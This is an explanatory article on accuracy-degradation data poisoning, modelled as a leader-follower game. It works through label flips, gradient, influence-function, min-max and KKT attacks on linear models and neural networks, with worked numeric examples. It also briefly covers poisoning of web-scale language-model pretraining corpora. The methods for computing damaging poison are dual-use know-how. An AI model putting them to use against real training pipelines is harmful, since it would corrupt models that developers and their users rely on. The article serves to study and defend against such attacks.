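# Data poisoning as a Stackelberg game: attacks that lower the accuracy of linear models and neural networks

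## What is an accuracy-degradation attack?

Data poisoning is the corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In an accuracy-degradation attack, the poisoner wants the trained model to make more errors across its whole task, so that a digit reader misreads more digits of every kind or a spam filter missorts more mail. Papers also call this an indiscriminate, untargeted or availability attack, the last because a model that errs often enough is unusable. The first known poisoning attack, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates to 2006, was an accuracy-degradation attack on a program that generated signatures of computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The strongest results since then concern simple linear models. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) points out that neural networks have proved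 harder to damage. It is not obvious whether this is because the networks are robust or because the attacks are weak.

Poisoning can serve narrower aims. In a targeted attack, the poisoner wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as a particular photograph, and otherwise work as before. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. A backdoor attack therefore requires control over inputs at test time as well as over training data, while accuracy degradation requires only the training data. Accuracy degradation is also much more conspicuous, and NIST notes that routine monitoring of a model's performance usually reveals it.

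### Exposure and documented cases

The threat gets attention because developers gather training data from sources they do not control. According to NIST, an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Guidance from the NSA and other American and Australian agencies (2025) lists maliciously modified data as one of three main areas of data-security risk in AI. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that text added by outsiders to web pages could get through crawling and filtering into about 0.13% of a web-scale corpus, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one such corpus. They name degraded model quality among the attacker's possible aims. But they only simulated the insertion, and their trained models showed shifts in preference between rival companies, which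 is different from a fall in accuracy.

Attempts to poison deployed models are documented, but none of the sources cited here documents a deployed model whose overall accuracy measurably fell as a result. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) describes at least four large campaigns between November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam". It gives no resulting loss of accuracy, and the spammers wanted errors in their own favour rather than general degradation. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because trolls had steered it into offensive posts. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) classes this case as data poisoning but also gives no accuracy figure. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists whose stated goal is general degradation, but it doesn't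 report any measured effect. The clearest success was in the laboratory, where Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless.

### What training does, and where poison enters

Training a classifier means choosing numbers. The model has adjustable weights, w, and a loss function, L, measures how badly the model with those weights fits a set of labelled examples, D. The training procedure searches for the weights with the lowest loss:

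w\* = argmin<sub>w</sub> L(D, w)

A common loss is cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example's label. An example whose label gets a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1, while one whose label gets 0.01 contributes about 4.6. The loss treats poisoned and clean examples alike, so a single badly fitted poisoned example adds as much to the total as some forty well-fitted ones, and training tends to move the weights to fit it. This is difficult for the attacker to exploit because thousands of clean examples push the weights the other way.

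A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. To classify a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, it multiplies each of the 784 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results. It does this with a separate set of weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. The usual examples are logistic regression, which turns the sums into probabilities, and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to separate two classes by a wide margin. A linear model's boundary between two classes is always flat. A neural network passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums with a non-linear function between them, so its boundaries can bend.

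For poisoning, the more important difference is the shape of the loss. With a linear model, the usual losses are convex functions of the weights, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never runs below the surface. If no small change to the weights lowers a convex loss, then no other weights give a lower loss. If the learner also adds the usual squared penalty on large weights, exactly one set of weights minimizes the total. An attacker who knows the data and the loss can then calculate the weights that training will reach from any starting point.

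A neural network's loss is non-convex. It has many local minima, and the random starting weights and the order of the examples help determine which one training ends up near. Lu and colleagues say that earlier attacks did poorly on neural networks because some relied on convexity in their formulation and others took too long to compute on large models and datasets.

### What the attacker can do and know

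An attacker may add examples to the training set or alter existing ones. Adding examples requires only that the learner (whoever trains the model) accepts data from outside. Altering them requires access to the learner's own database. Lu and colleagues consider this less realistic, except when a data owner spoils a whole dataset to stop others from training on it. Most of the attacks that matter for comparing linear models with neural networks add examples.

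Attackers also differ in which part of a training example they can corrupt. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only the label, attacks that change only the input, and attacks that change both or fabricate the whole example. An attack is "clean-label" if the attacker can't control the labels. NIST gives malware detection as a natural case, because anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns its label.

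Lu and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge into these classes:

- A *training-data-only* attacker sees the training data and nothing else.
- A *training-only* attacker also knows the type of model and the training procedure.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has the test data as well.

(The labels are not standard. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, use "training-only" for any attack that needs no access to inputs at test time, whatever the attacker knows.)

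Most of the serious attacks assume a training-only attacker, who does not have the test set. Perfect knowledge is a less realistic assumption because test data are often proprietary, but attacks that use only the training data tend to be weak against neural networks. The attacker needs a substitute for the test set to estimate the damage, so Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the clean training data. Even the training-only assumption is generous, because few outsiders know a company's complete training set and its training recipe. NIST defends assumptions this strong as a way to test a system against the worst case. The published accuracy drops show what a very well-informed attacker achieved, and an attacker who knows less would normally achieve less.

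### Counting the poison

The attacker's budget is the poisoning ratio, ε: the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points. A second measure, the poisoned share λ, gives the poisoned points as a fraction of the whole mixed set. One follows from the other:

λ = ε / (1 + ε)

If the clean training set has 42,000 images and ε = 3%, the attacker adds 1,260 images, which brings the total to 43,260 and makes λ 2.9%. The distinction hardly matters at this level. With ε = 100%, the attacker adds 42,000 images and λ is 50%, so half of the training set is still clean. To raise λ to 90%, the attacker would have to add nine poisoned images for every clean one, and λ can never reach 100% by adding images. Readers who compare papers need to check whether a percentage refers to ε or λ.

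The budget also gives a rough standard for judging an attack. If adding 3% more data lowers the model's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, the attack is weak. Lu and colleagues say they would ideally want a drop far larger than ε, as seems possible in simpler settings, and they list their failure to achieve one as a limitation of their work.

### Label flips and the usual test bed

The simplest attack is the label flip. The attacker takes ordinary examples, gives them wrong labels, such as labelling a picture of a 3 as a 7, and adds them to the training set. This requires no knowledge of the model and no optimisation, so it is a natural baseline for more sophisticated attacks. The wrong labels can be random or follow a rule. Lu and colleagues give the rule y ← 10 − y for digits, but this cannot be exactly what they ran, because it leaves every 5 correctly labelled and gives every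 0 the label 10, which is not a class.

Two image collections recur in the experiments. MNIST contains handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and lorries, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. After setting aside their 30%, Lu and colleagues had 42,000 clean training images from MNIST and 35,000 from CIFAR-10. They attacked four types of model:

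- logistic regression;
- a plain neural network with three layers;
- a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image;
- ResNet-18, a much deeper convolutional network with 18 layers and shortcut connections between them.

The table gives each model's accuracy after clean training and the accuracy drop, in percentage points, that label flips caused at ε = 3%.

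| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop after label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 |

With 10,000 test images, a drop of 0.01 points is a single image. On MNIST, label flips reduced the number of correct answers by 152 for logistic regression, five for the three-layer network and one for the convolutional network. Drops of one or five images aren't evidence that the attack worked, because two clean training runs can easily differ by more. Even with a huge budget of ε = 100%, the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. Such small losses make sense if the wrong labels are scattered at random. Half of the mixed set still carries the right label,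 while each of the nine wrong labels for a given digit gets under 6%, so the right label is still by far the most common. If the attack instead always changed 3 to 7, the two labels would be tied for images of a 3.

A small drop in accuracy can still matter when the clean model is very good. A network with 98.04% accuracy makes 196 mistakes on the MNIST test set, and a drop of 1.5 points would raise that to 346, an increase of over 75%.

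Many earlier experiments used easier data, such as only the 1s and 7s of MNIST (about 13,000 training images), a set of 1,800 dog and fish images, or random samples of 1,000 or 100 images. Their results are therefore hard to compare with those on full datasets. When Lu and colleagues kept ε at 3% and enlarged the training set, two well-known older attacks became less effective, so a large drop in accuracy on a few hundred images may mostly disappear on 42,000.

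To test an attack, the experimenter first trains a model on clean data and records its test accuracy. The attack algorithm then produces the poisoned points. The experimenter discards any model the algorithm used, trains a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned points together, and measures its accuracy on the same test images. The accuracy drop is the clean model's accuracy minus the new model's. Both training runs use the same settings and the same number of passes over the data, because a model that got less training the second time would score lower even without poison. The new model starts from scratch because a real learner would train that way after collecting the data. This also makes the attacker's task harder, since the poisoned points must be final before this training begins and must still lower accuracy once the learner has found the best weights for the mixture.

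## Why is poisoning modelled as a game in which the attacker moves first?

In an accuracy-degradation attack, the attacker poisons the data before the learner trains on it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this order of play between competing firms in 1934. In a Stackelberg game, a leader makes a move that it can't take back, and a follower sees the move and chooses its own best reply. The leader can work out these replies in advance, so it picks the move that will leave it best off once the follower has replied. In data poisoning, the attacker leads by choosing the poisoned points, and the learner follows by training on the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

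### The attacker's problem and the learner's problem

Lu and colleagues write this game as one optimisation problem inside another, known as a bi-level problem:

maximise L(D<sub>v</sub>, w\*) over D<sub>p</sub>, where w\* ∈ argmin<sub>w</sub> L(D<sub>tr</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub>, w)

L and w are the loss and the weights, as before. The other symbols have these meanings:

- D<sub>tr</sub> is the clean training set.
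- D<sub>p</sub> is the set of poisoned points, and its size is ε times the size of D<sub>tr</sub>.
- D<sub>tr</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub> is the two sets together, on which the learner trains.
- D<sub>v</sub> is the validation set, the attacker's substitute for the test set.
- w\* is the set of weights that training produces. The sign ∈ means "is one of", because several sets of weights may tie for the lowest loss.

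The inner problem, after the word "where", is ordinary training. The outer problem is the attacker's, who can change the weights only by changing the training data. The same structure also fits narrower aims, such as targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues point out that the outer problem then becomes a minimisation too, because the attacker wants a low loss on the wrong answer for the chosen input.

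The two players apply the same loss function to different data, so the game is not zero-sum: the attacker's gain is not exactly the learner's loss. The learner wants a model that does well on new data, and the attacker wants one that does badly. But the learner can't minimise the loss on data it hasn't seen, so it minimises the loss on its training set, which includes the poison.

### A game with one poisoned number

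A very small case shows how the attacker's reasoning works. The learner has ten clean numbers with a mean of 1 and wants to estimate that mean. The attacker may add one number, x, anywhere between −5 and 5. The learner uses least squares, which means choosing the estimate w with the smallest sum of squared distances to all eleven numbers. That estimate is their average:

w\* = (10 + x) / 11

The attacker wants w\* to be as far as possible from 1. If the validation numbers also have a mean of 1, their average squared distance from the estimate is (w\* − 1)² plus a constant that nobody can influence. Substituting the learner's reply gives

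(w\* − 1)² = (x − 1)² / 121

This is 16/121 (about 0.13) at x = 5 and 36/121 (about 0.30) at x = −5. The attacker's best choice is therefore −5, which moves the estimate from 1 to 5/11.

Now take an attacker who treats the estimate as fixed. For this attacker the loss is (w − 1)² plus a constant, and x does not appear in it. Its derivative with respect to x is zero everywhere, so an attacker who tried to improve x by small steps in the direction of higher loss would never leave the starting point. The attacker has to count the effect of x on the estimate. One more unit of x moves w\* by 1/11, and the chain rule gives the total gradient:

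2(w\* − 1) × 1/11 = 2(x − 1) / 121

At x = 0 this is negative, so the attacker should lower x, and repeated steps take x to −5. For a model with thousands of weights, the hard part is computing how much the trained weights change for each change in the poison, which was 1/11 in this example.

Lu and colleagues found support for this on MNIST. In one version of their attack, the simulated learner never retrained while the attacker adjusted the poison, and accuracy fell by only 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network. When the learner took 20 training steps after each of the attacker's steps, accuracy fell by 2.79 and 1.50 points.

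But following the total gradient doesn't guarantee the best attack. An attacker who starts at x = 2 finds a positive gradient and climbs to 5, which does less than half as much damage as −5. The attacker's problem has two peaks even though the learner's problem is convex. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, note that bi-level problems are NP-hard even when every function is linear, which means that no known method solves all of them efficiently. Practical attacks on large models use approximate solutions, so they may miss more damaging poison.

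### Why simultaneous moves don't work

Game theorists more often study players who move at the same time. The usual solution for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing only their own. This isn't useful for the ten numbers, because every x between −5 and 5, paired with the resulting average of the eleven numbers, is a Nash equilibrium. With w held fixed, the attacker's loss is the same for every x, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The learner gains nothing by switching either, as long as w is that average. One of these equilibria is x = 1 with an estimate of 1, where the attacker does no damage.

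The same holds for any model under the bi-level formula, because the poisoned points do not appear in L(D<sub>v</sub>, w). Any poison, however weak, forms a Nash equilibrium with the model trained on it. Letting the attacker move first removes this problem, because the attacker can then compare the models that different poisons would produce. This order is also realistic, since a learner can't train on data it hasn't yet collected.

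The learner is an unusual follower because it sees the attacker's move, the poisoned points in its training set, without knowing which points they are. This doesn't change the formula, because the learner runs the same training procedure on whatever data it has.

### When training has more than one answer

The estimate in the example is unique, but a neural network can reach the same training loss with many different sets of weights, and these can differ in their predictions on new data. The formula does not settle which of them the learner ends up with, so the attacker needs a further assumption. If S(D<sub>p</sub>) is the set of weights that tie for the lowest training loss, there are two standard versions:

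- **Optimistic:** max over D<sub>p</sub> of the *highest* validation loss in S(D<sub>p</sub>). The attacker assumes that ties break in its favour.
- **Pessimistic:** max over D<sub>p</sub> of the *lowest* validation loss in S(D<sub>p</sub>). The attacker assumes that ties break against it and chooses the poison that still does the most damage.

The optimistic and pessimistic attackers can expect very different amounts of damage. Suppose the learner of the ten numbers has two weights, and the model predicts w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> for every training example but only w<sub>1</sub> for some of the validation examples, where the right answer is 1. After the attacker adds −5, training fixes only the sum of the weights, at 5/11. The optimistic attacker can assume that w<sub>1</sub> is a million, while the pessimistic attacker has to assume that it is exactly 1, which causes no damage on those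 examples. Actual training would produce neither value. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero moves them equally and stops at 5/22 each.

In Brückner and Scheffer's game the learner moves first, and they chose the pessimistic version, in which the learner prepares for whichever of the adversary's best replies hurts it most. Lu and colleagues write only that w\* is one of the minimisers. In practice, their attacker uses the weights that one run of gradient descent reaches. The learner's new model may end up with different weights from the ones the attacker designed the poison for.

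### Replacing two losses with one

The full problem would be easier if both players used the same loss on the same data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, arrived at such a version while looking for an upper limit on the damage that any attacker could do. Their argument starts from the loss on new data. If the training set is large and the model isn't too flexible, this loss is close to the average loss on the N clean training examples. No single example can have a negative loss, so adding the losses of the poisoned points can only raise the total. If ℓ is the loss on one example, then

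test loss ≈ (1/N) Σ<sub>clean</sub> ℓ ≤ (1/N) Σ<sub>clean and poisoned</sub> ℓ

The sum on the right is what the learner minimises in training. An attacker who maximises this sum, instead of the validation loss, plays a zero-sum game:

max over D<sub>p</sub> of min<sub>w</sub> L(D<sub>tr</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub>, w)

This zero-sum reduction is convenient because the poisoned points now appear in the attacker's own loss. The gradient no longer vanishes when the attacker holds the model fixed. Steinhardt and colleagues simplified the problem further by swapping the order of max and min, which can only raise the value and so still gives an upper limit. With the model fixed, the attacker's best move is to find the worst-fitted example that the learner would accept and to spend the whole budget on copies of it. The learner then has to solve

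min<sub>w</sub> [ (1/N) L(D<sub>tr</sub>, w) + ε × max ℓ(w; x, y) ]

where L is the summed loss and the max runs over all acceptable examples (x, y). For a linear model with a convex loss, this is a convex problem. Solving it step by step also produces a list of poisoned points. On a collection of film reviews, such points raised the test error of a linear SVM from 12% to 23% with ε = 3%, even though the learner removed outliers before training. The reduction can therefore produce strong attacks on linear models.

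The weakness of the zero-sum reduction is that it also rewards the attacker for a high loss on the poisoned points. If the ten clean numbers from before all equal 1 and the poisoned number is x = −5, the learner's total squared error is 32.7, of which 29.8 comes from the poisoned number and only 3.0 from the clean ones. The zero-sum attacker still correctly picks −5 here, but mostly because of the loss on the poisoned number.

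A slight change to the example makes the zero-sum attack harmless. Let all ten clean numbers be 0, and let the attacker add two numbers between −5 and 5. The most harmful choice is to put both at the same end. Two copies of −5 move the estimate to −0.83 and give a total training loss of 41.7. The zero-sum attacker instead adds −5 and 5, because this pair gives the maximum training loss of 50. But the two numbers cancel, so the estimate stays at 0.

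A neural network gives the attacker a further difficulty. It may be flexible enough to fit the poisoned points and still predict clean data correctly, so that nothing the attacker adds does much damage. Lu and colleagues object to the reduction on the ground that the loss on clean data can stay low whatever happens to the total. The attacker could try to prevent this by choosing poison that a damaged model would fit well, since the upper limit is close to the true damage only when the loss on the poison is small. That contradicts an objective that rewards a high loss on the poison. (The objection has less force when the attacker can alter the entire training set, since there are then no untouched examples for the model to learn from.)

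Lu and colleagues tested the reduction on MNIST at ε = 3%, using their own gradient-based attack for both versions of the game. The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Model | Full game | Zero-sum reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| Small convolutional network | 1.11 | −0.42 |

A negative drop means that the poisoned model did better than the clean one. With poisoning, the convolutional network's errors on the 10,000 test images fell from 87 to 45. Lu and colleagues don't explain this improvement, but the added images, which keep their correct labels in this attack, may have served as extra training data.

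The comparison clearly favours the full game, but it is weaker evidence against the zero-sum reduction than it looks. The paper also tests a separate zero-sum attack, Min-max, which builds on the work of Steinhardt and colleagues. Min-max lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.55 points, nearly as much as the full game did. The 0.02 in the table must therefore be partly due to the algorithm that Lu and colleagues used for the zero-sum game, and not only to the game itself. For the two neural networks, the paper gives the same accuracies for Min-max as for the zero-sum version of its own attack, 98.07% and 99.55%. Two different attacks would be unlikely to agree to the second decimal on both networks, so these may be the same runs reported twice. The evidence that zero-sum attacks fail on neural networks would then come from only one set of runs.

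### Who should lead?

The first games between classifiers and adversaries dealt with attacks other than poisoning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled a spammer who rewrites messages so that a trained filter lets them through. (In the original definition, the adversary alters the instances to be classified, although Lu and colleagues describe it as altering the training set.) Each player's payoff includes losses as well as gains. Every change to a message lowers the spammer's payoff, so the spammer stops when further disguise would lose more than getting through would gain.

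Dalvi and colleagues treated the players as moving simultaneously and defined the Nash equilibrium of this game, but they gave up on computing it in general. With only ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible messages, and the number of ways to sort them into spam and not spam has 309 digits. They also doubted that real opponents play optimally, which an equilibrium requires. They had the players take turns instead. The defender builds a filter on the assumption that nobody is tampering, the spammer finds the best disguise against that filter, and the defender adapts the filter to the disguise.

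Liu and Chawla introduced the Stackelberg game to this field in 2009. According to Lu and colleagues, Liu and Chawla's adversary moved first and altered the whole training set of a linear classifier, and they searched for its best move with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the more successful candidates. *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) again described a Stackelberg game, this time with convex losses, but solved for a Nash equilibrium. The two can be compatible because the later game, as Lu and colleagues describe it, was constant-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, the leader's best move and the follower's reply can also form a Nash equilibrium. They do in the zero-sum game with ten clean numbers of mean 1 and one poisoned number. The estimate 5/11 is the best reply to −5, and −5 is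 the allowed number furthest from 5/11, so neither player gains by switching.

In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the learner moves first instead by publishing a spam filter, and the senders study it and adapt. They argued that simultaneous play is safe for the learner only if the adversary is rational, the equilibrium is unique and the adversary knows nothing about the filter. A spammer who can send test messages violates the last condition. They also considered zero-sum games too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which isn't the exact opposite of the learner's goal of an accurate filter.

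They criticised models in which the adversary leads, arguing that an adversary is unlikely to reveal how the data will change before the learner commits to a model. This objection is fair when spammers respond to a finished filter, but it doesn't apply to poisoning, where the adversary's data must arrive before training to affect the model.

Lu and colleagues consider it realistic for either the attacker or the learner to move first, depending on how aware the learner is of poisoning. When they ran their attack on MNIST with the learner moving first, the drop in accuracy shrank from 2.79 to 2.56 percentage points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.06 for the three-layer network, and from 1.11 to 0.47 for the convolutional network. They conclude that a model is more robust if the learner moves first, even without any defence.

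This result is hard to interpret. If the learner really committed to its weights first, no later poison could change them and the drop in accuracy would be zero. The attacker must therefore have had some other objective in the reversed game, but Lu and colleagues do not say what it was. If they used their normal test, they also trained a new model on the finished poison, so the learner moved last in both conditions. The experiment would then compare two ways of computing poison, and would not show how much protection a learner could gain by moving first.

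A learner can lead more usefully by committing to a rule instead of to weights. In the game that Steinhardt and colleagues studied, the learner first decides which examples it will accept, the attacker chooses poison with full knowledge of that decision, and the learner then trains. In the first example, a learner could announce that it will discard any number below −2. The attacker's best choice is then 5 instead of −5, and the estimate becomes 15/11. The rule reduces the squared error from 0.30 to 0.13.

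### What the game adds to the optimisation problem

Zhao and colleagues describe the same pair of problems as "inner" and "outer" optimisation, with no leader or follower. Lu and colleagues accept that the formulas are equivalent but prefer the language of games because it draws attention to the order of moves. A bi-level formula also fixes an order, but a reader can easily overlook it. The history above suggests that the language of games has a real advantage here, because Dalvi and colleagues, Liu and Chawla, and Brückner and Scheffer all studied a learner and an adversary but made different assumptions about who moves first and what the second player sees.

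Modelling poisoning as a game also let Lu and colleagues use existing methods from game theory. The algorithm behind their attack came from earlier work on leader-follower and minimax problems, and they could recognise an older poisoning attack as a version of a technique for training generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete.

The drawback of the word "game" is that it suggests two strategists, when the follower in the bi-level formula is only a training procedure. A learner who suspected an attack could inspect the data, drop some of it or use a different loss. Each of these would change the inner problem, and poison designed for the old one might no longer work.

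## How are linear models poisoned?

In the game with one poisoned number, increasing x by 1 moved the learner's estimate by 1/11, which the attacker could calculate from the formula for an average. Logistic regression and the SVM have no such formula for their weights, so a computer finds them by a step-by-step search. An attacker can still calculate how the trained weights respond to a change in the poison. Most attacks on linear models either use that calculation or try to get a similar result with less computation.

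### How trained weights respond to poison

Let L now stand for the learner's training loss on the clean and poisoned data together, and let x be the input of one poisoned point. Training ends at the weights w\* where the loss has no slope:

∂L/∂w = 0 at w = w\*

This is still true after the attacker changes x and the learner retrains, so the weights must move by exactly the amount that brings the slope back to zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to x gives one term for the change in the weights and one for the direct effect of x:

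H · dw\*/dx + ∂²L/∂w∂x = 0

Solving for the change in the weights gives

dw\*/dx = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂x

The method is known as implicit differentiation, because it finds the derivative of w\* without a formula for w\* itself. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way. The other factor, ∂²L/∂w∂x, is the change in the poisoned point's pull on the weights as its input changes. If L<sub>v</sub> is the validation loss, the chain rule then gives the total gradient:

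dL<sub>v</sub>/dx = −(∂L<sub>v</sub>/∂w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂x

We can check the formula on the game with one poisoned number, where L is the sum of (w − number)² over all eleven numbers. The second derivative of L with respect to w is 22, and the mixed derivative with respect to w and x is −2. The formula gives dw\*/dx = 2/22 = 1/11, as before.

With a convex loss, the slope is zero only at the best weights, so the attacker can replace the inner problem with one equation. A non-convex loss can also have zero slope at poor local minima and at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The attacker also needs H to have an inverse, which it lacks if the loss is completely flat in some direction. A pixel that is black in every training image creates a flat direction, because its weight never affects a prediction.

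Convex losses can have flat directions, but the usual squared penalty on large weights, c‖w‖², removes them by adding 2c to the curvature in every direction. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) can therefore replace the training of a logistic regression with the zero-slope equation without changing the attacker's problem.

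The calculation is practical for linear models but still takes a fair amount of compute. Logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits has 7,850 weights, so H has about 62 million entries. The attacker also has to retrain the model and solve a new system of equations after every change to the poison.

### Gradient attacks on classifiers

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used this approach to add a single harmful example to an SVM's training set. The attacker fixes the example's label in advance and optimises only its input.

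The SVM requires extra care because its usual loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), has a kink. Here the label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the model's weighted sum. An example well on its own side of the boundary has zero loss and no effect on the weights. An example on the wrong side, or too close to the boundary, has a fixed, maximum influence on them. Only the influence of examples exactly on the margin can change as the poison moves. The derivative is therefore valid only until an example crosses from one group to another, so Biggio and colleagues keep each step small.

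Their algorithm starts with a copy of an ordinary image, such as a 7, and labels it 1. It retrains the SVM, computes the total gradient of the validation loss, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises this loss, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The 7 gradually straightens until it resembles a 1.

In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, with 100 training images from a pair of MNIST digits, one such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image did much less damage before the algorithm modified it. These are impressive results for ε = 1%, but a training set of 100 images is tiny, and the damage varied a lot from one random sample to another.

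Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the calculation to a broad family of learners with convex objectives. When training has constraints, they replaced the zero-slope equation with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the optimum of a constrained problem. Their attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, and tries to bring the trained weights close to target parameters while changing the data as little as possible.

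In one of Mei and Zhu's experiments, the attacker's target was a spam filter that ignores the word "credit". Mei and Zhu measure the attacker's effort as the sum of squared changes to the data, multiplied by a constant set for each experiment. The attack reached the target with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from all 4,601 emails. In another experiment, the target was an SVM that judges wine almost entirely by its alcohol content, and the attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method. These results show that an attacker can steer a linear model quite precisely. Mei and Zhu did not measure accuracy in either experiment, so the results don't show how much general damage is possible.

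An attacker can also use the same matrix H to predict a new point's effect before adding it. An influence function estimates the shift in the weights by multiplying −H⁻¹ by the slope of the new point's loss. In the number game, the ten clean numbers give H = 20, and the new point's loss has slope 2(1 − x) at the current estimate of 1. The predicted shift is therefore (x − 1)/10, while the true shift is (x − 1)/11. For x = −5, these are −0.60 and −0.55. The approximation is fairly good even with ten numbers, and it requires no retraining.

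Koh and Liang used influence functions in a 2017 poisoning attack on dog and fish images, but Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the attack targeted specific test images. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later developed an influence attack that lowers accuracy on the whole test set, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

### Regression

Models that predict a number are often easier to analyse because their weights do have a formula. For ridge regression, which is least squares with the squared penalty on the weights, it is

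w\* = (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the numbers to predict, and I is the identity matrix. If the attacker changes only y, the weights shift in proportion to each change, and some attacks have exact solutions.

The best way to poison a linear model depends on how the attacker measures the changes to the data. Mei and Zhu give an example with ordinary least squares (c = 0). Records from 1900 to 2000 show Lake Mendota in Wisconsin losing about 0.1 frozen days a year, and their attacker wants to hide the warming trend by falsifying the counts. Minimising the sum of squared changes tilts the whole record slightly, and with a slope of exactly −0.1, no year changes by more than five days. If the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes instead, only the last year changes, but it gains about 172 frozen days and becomes an extreme outlier.

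Jagielski and colleagues studied gradient attacks and defences for linear regression in 2018. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) deals with a harder version of the problem, in which the data includes categories, such as a person's occupation, and the attacker can't use a gradient to choose which category to switch to. The paper represents the categories as yes-or-no choices in the bi-level problem and uses a heuristic to search for good solutions. The heuristic beat the benchmark attack on every dataset in the paper, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best attack. According to Moreira Costa and colleagues, exact solutions were possible only for toy examples.

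*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still follows the total gradient, which it calls the "hypergradient". The attacker replaces some clean examples with copies of randomly chosen ones, then adjusts all the copies together, retraining the model from scratch after each adjustment.

Poisoned regression is also a test problem for general bi-level solvers. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses a version in which the attacker can alter the target values of 100 training points, with a limit on the total change. The solver maximises the loss on a validation set, and the paper also measures the error on separate test data to check that the damage extends beyond the examples used in the optimisation.

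### An attack with an upper limit on the damage

A gradient attack can stop at a minor peak, as it did in the number game from a start at x = 2. The min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues avoids this by solving the zero-sum reduction, which is convex for a linear model after the order of max and min is swapped. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the acceptable example that the current model fits worst, and add it to the list of poisoned points.
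2. Adjust the model to fit the clean data and this new example slightly better.

Each round adds one point to the list until it has the required number of poisoned points. Each round also gives an upper limit on the damage, because for any model the clean loss plus ε times the worst loss on an acceptable point is at least the value of the zero-sum game. The attacker keeps the lowest of these upper limits. Training on the finished list gives a lower limit, and Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the two shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows.

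The method therefore comes close to the best zero-sum attack. However, the limit can be far above the highest loss an attack can cause on clean data, because it also counts the loss on the poisoned points. The limit assumes that new data closely matches the clean training data and that discarding outliers doesn't remove much clean data.

Steinhardt and colleagues considered an idealised learner that knows the true centre of each class and discards examples far from it. They calculated that no attack could push the error of an SVM trained this way above about 7% on the 1s and 7s of MNIST or 10% on the dog and fish images. The attacks they ran against this learner on these datasets never took the error above 4%, even with ε = 30%. A real learner has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison, so the attacker can distort the filter itself. With ε = 30%, such an attack raised the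 error on the 1s and 7s to 40%. On the film reviews, attacks with ε = 3% did great damage even when the learner knew the true centres.

### Starting from a target

Koh and colleagues found a way to avoid much of the work by using the zero-slope equation in reverse. Instead of choosing poison and calculating the weights, their KKT attack first fixes a set of target parameters w<sub>t</sub> that makes many errors on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. It then looks for poisoned points that satisfy

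(slope from clean data) + (slope from poisoned data) + (slope from penalty) = 0 at w = w<sub>t</sub>

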